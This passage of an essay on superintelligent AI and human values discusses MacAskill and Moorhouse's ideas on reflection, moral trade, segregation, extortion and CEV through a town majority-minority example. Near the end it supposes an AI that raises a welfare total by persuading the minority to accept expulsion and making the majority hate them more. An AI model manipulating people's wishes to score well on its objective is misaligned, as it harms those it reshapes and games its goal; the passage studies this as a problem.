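Even if reflection would change people's values, they might not want to act on the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly agree with them, and ask these advisers how to carry out their policies, not whether their values are mistaken. People could use a superintelligent AI in the same way, telling it to reason from beliefs they refuse to question, such as a religious doctrine or the overriding importance of their own nation.

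Acting on a preference that might not survive reflection need not be stupid or wicked. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He may suspect that after countless years of reflection he could no longer justify caring more about his partner than about a stranger, and he may buy the present anyway. Having the AI explain the reasoning might not help. A conclusion that takes millions of years to reach could be as hard to convey to him as the importance of online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest.

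Some people who work on AI safety fear that whole communities will protect their beliefs like this. In one scenario, a pastor asks an AI how contact with AI will affect his congregation. It answers that the members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and recommends content filters, lessons to prepare children for doubts, and ways to monitor what they read. Parents who isolate their children today have to check every book themselves, and the children may later struggle to find good jobs. An AI could write thousands of excellent novels that fit the community's beliefs, and in a society where nobody needed a job, isolation would have few drawbacks. If medicine also kept the elders alive, no new generation would replace them, and Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 might still be teaching that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

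That belief does the neighbours no harm, but a community could preserve its contempt for them by the same methods. The parents would also have a legitimate reason to want the filters, because AI could fill the outside world with material designed to exploit their children. If an AI refused to help, it would leave these families exposed to that material, but if it gave them whatever they asked for, Martin's children would grow up knowing the minority only from stories he had approved. The scenario assumes that AI advisers will defend any belief and that children will have no access to other advisers. A law could guarantee children an independent adviser, though parents would fight over who controlled it.

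CEV was meant to get around this sort of refusal by working out what people would want if they did listen. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more cautious when its conclusion would be harder to explain to the person as he is now. His definition also requires the AI to extrapolate people in the way they wish, so perhaps a devout man could insist that it leave his faith alone, and Martin could insist on the same for his loyalty to his own people.

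### Trade, separation and threats

People who never agree can still bargain, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find this more promising than universal agreement. They call a bargain made for moral reasons a moral trade. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie's promise to stop littering, and both will think the world has improved. AI could make such bargains easier to find. Forethought also expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, but enemies would first have to trust the machine that enforced them, as Assadi's treaty bots showed.

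Trade has some uncomfortable results in the town. If the numbers are sums of money and the minority has a right to stay, the majority can offer each minority member 6 to leave. Each majority member would pay two-thirds of a unit and end up one-third better off, while each minority member would end up 1 better off. The town would become segregated with everyone's consent. If only 40 people remain hostile after reflection, they would pay at most 40 in total, and the minority would stay because it would refuse any offer below 50.

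| People still hostile | If the minority has a right to stay | If the majority has a right to expel it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | It accepts 60 to leave | It leaves with nothing |
| 40 | It stays | It stays, but pays the hostile people, say, 45 |

In the last case, ten people keep their homes by paying neighbours who despise them. Trade leaves both sides better off than no deal would, but it doesn't determine who should have which right to begin with. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the outcome of bargaining depends heavily on each side's power and on what happens if they fail to agree.

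Separate communities could help where people mainly dislike living together. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which people with common-sense values build their ideal society in the Milky Way, a smaller group with a different morality gets the other galaxies within reach, and both get nearly everything they want. On Earth, AI might provide a second town as good as the first, so the minority would lose less by moving. The gains are smaller when people want the same thing in incompatible forms. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who cares mostly about the environment. A second town also would not satisfy people who want to rule the minority or see it suffer.

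Separation would also end the everyday contact that usually reduces prejudice, so the hostility might last longer than if people had stayed together. Some people, such as Martin's daughter and her husband from the minority, would not fit into either town. A right to move between the towns would help them if Martin's town told them about it and the other town accepted them both. Within each town, a majority could still ban things that it doesn't value but others do.

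The more seriously people bargain, the more they can gain from threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Alice, who cares nothing about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who cares a great deal, gives her what she wants. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. Someone with the power to expel the minority could exploit the town in the same way, even if he had no feelings about them, so a minority could suffer in a society where nobody hated it. The ten would pay up to 50 to prevent their expulsion. If 20 members of the majority had come to care about the ten, and would each lose 3 if the ten had to leave, their compassion would raise the most he could demand to 110.

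According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future if terrible things count for more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. Decent people may also lose most of their resources to extortion because they are less willing to make threats. A legal system could forbid threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that all sides would accept an effective one. They say they have not studied the problem closely and that little has been published about it, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

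### Wishes that the AI can change

All these proposals treat people's wishes as something for the AI to discover, but a powerful AI would also influence them, whether by honest argument or by the kinds of manipulation discussed earlier. An instruction to give people what they want would not specify which wishes the AI should create. If it talked the majority out of its hostility, nobody would gain from exclusion and the total would be 0. If it instead persuaded the minority not to mind leaving, exclusion would produce a total of 90. An AI that maximised the total would choose the second option, and could reach 180 by also making the majority hate the minority twice as much.

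An AI that millions of people consult every day can't avoid influencing their wishes, so forbidding it to do so wouldn't work. Even chess programs have changed how people play chess. The AI could use the wishes people had before it existed, as recorded in surveys and on the internet, but these would include all the prejudices of the time and offer little guidance on possibilities that hardly anyone had yet considered. It could also try to estimate what people would want today if nobody had invented AI, but nobody could check its answer. A ban on methods that damage people's ability to think, such as terror or lies, would rule out the worst abuses. The AI would still have considerable freedom to influence people's values, since ordinary upbringings in different cultures produce very different values without damaging anyone's mind.

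Arbital's partial answer is that taking a pill that made you think murder was right would not make murder right. What is right for you depends on your current mind, extrapolated by argument and knowledge, not on the mind you would have after the pill. By this standard, an AI could not justify expelling the minority by first making them content to leave. But the standard also starts from Martin's current mind. To extrapolate it, the AI has to separate valid arguments from other things that would change his mind, and Arbital would have it use conditions that Martin himself would endorse. These might include a rule that nothing a member of the minority tells him counts as evidence.
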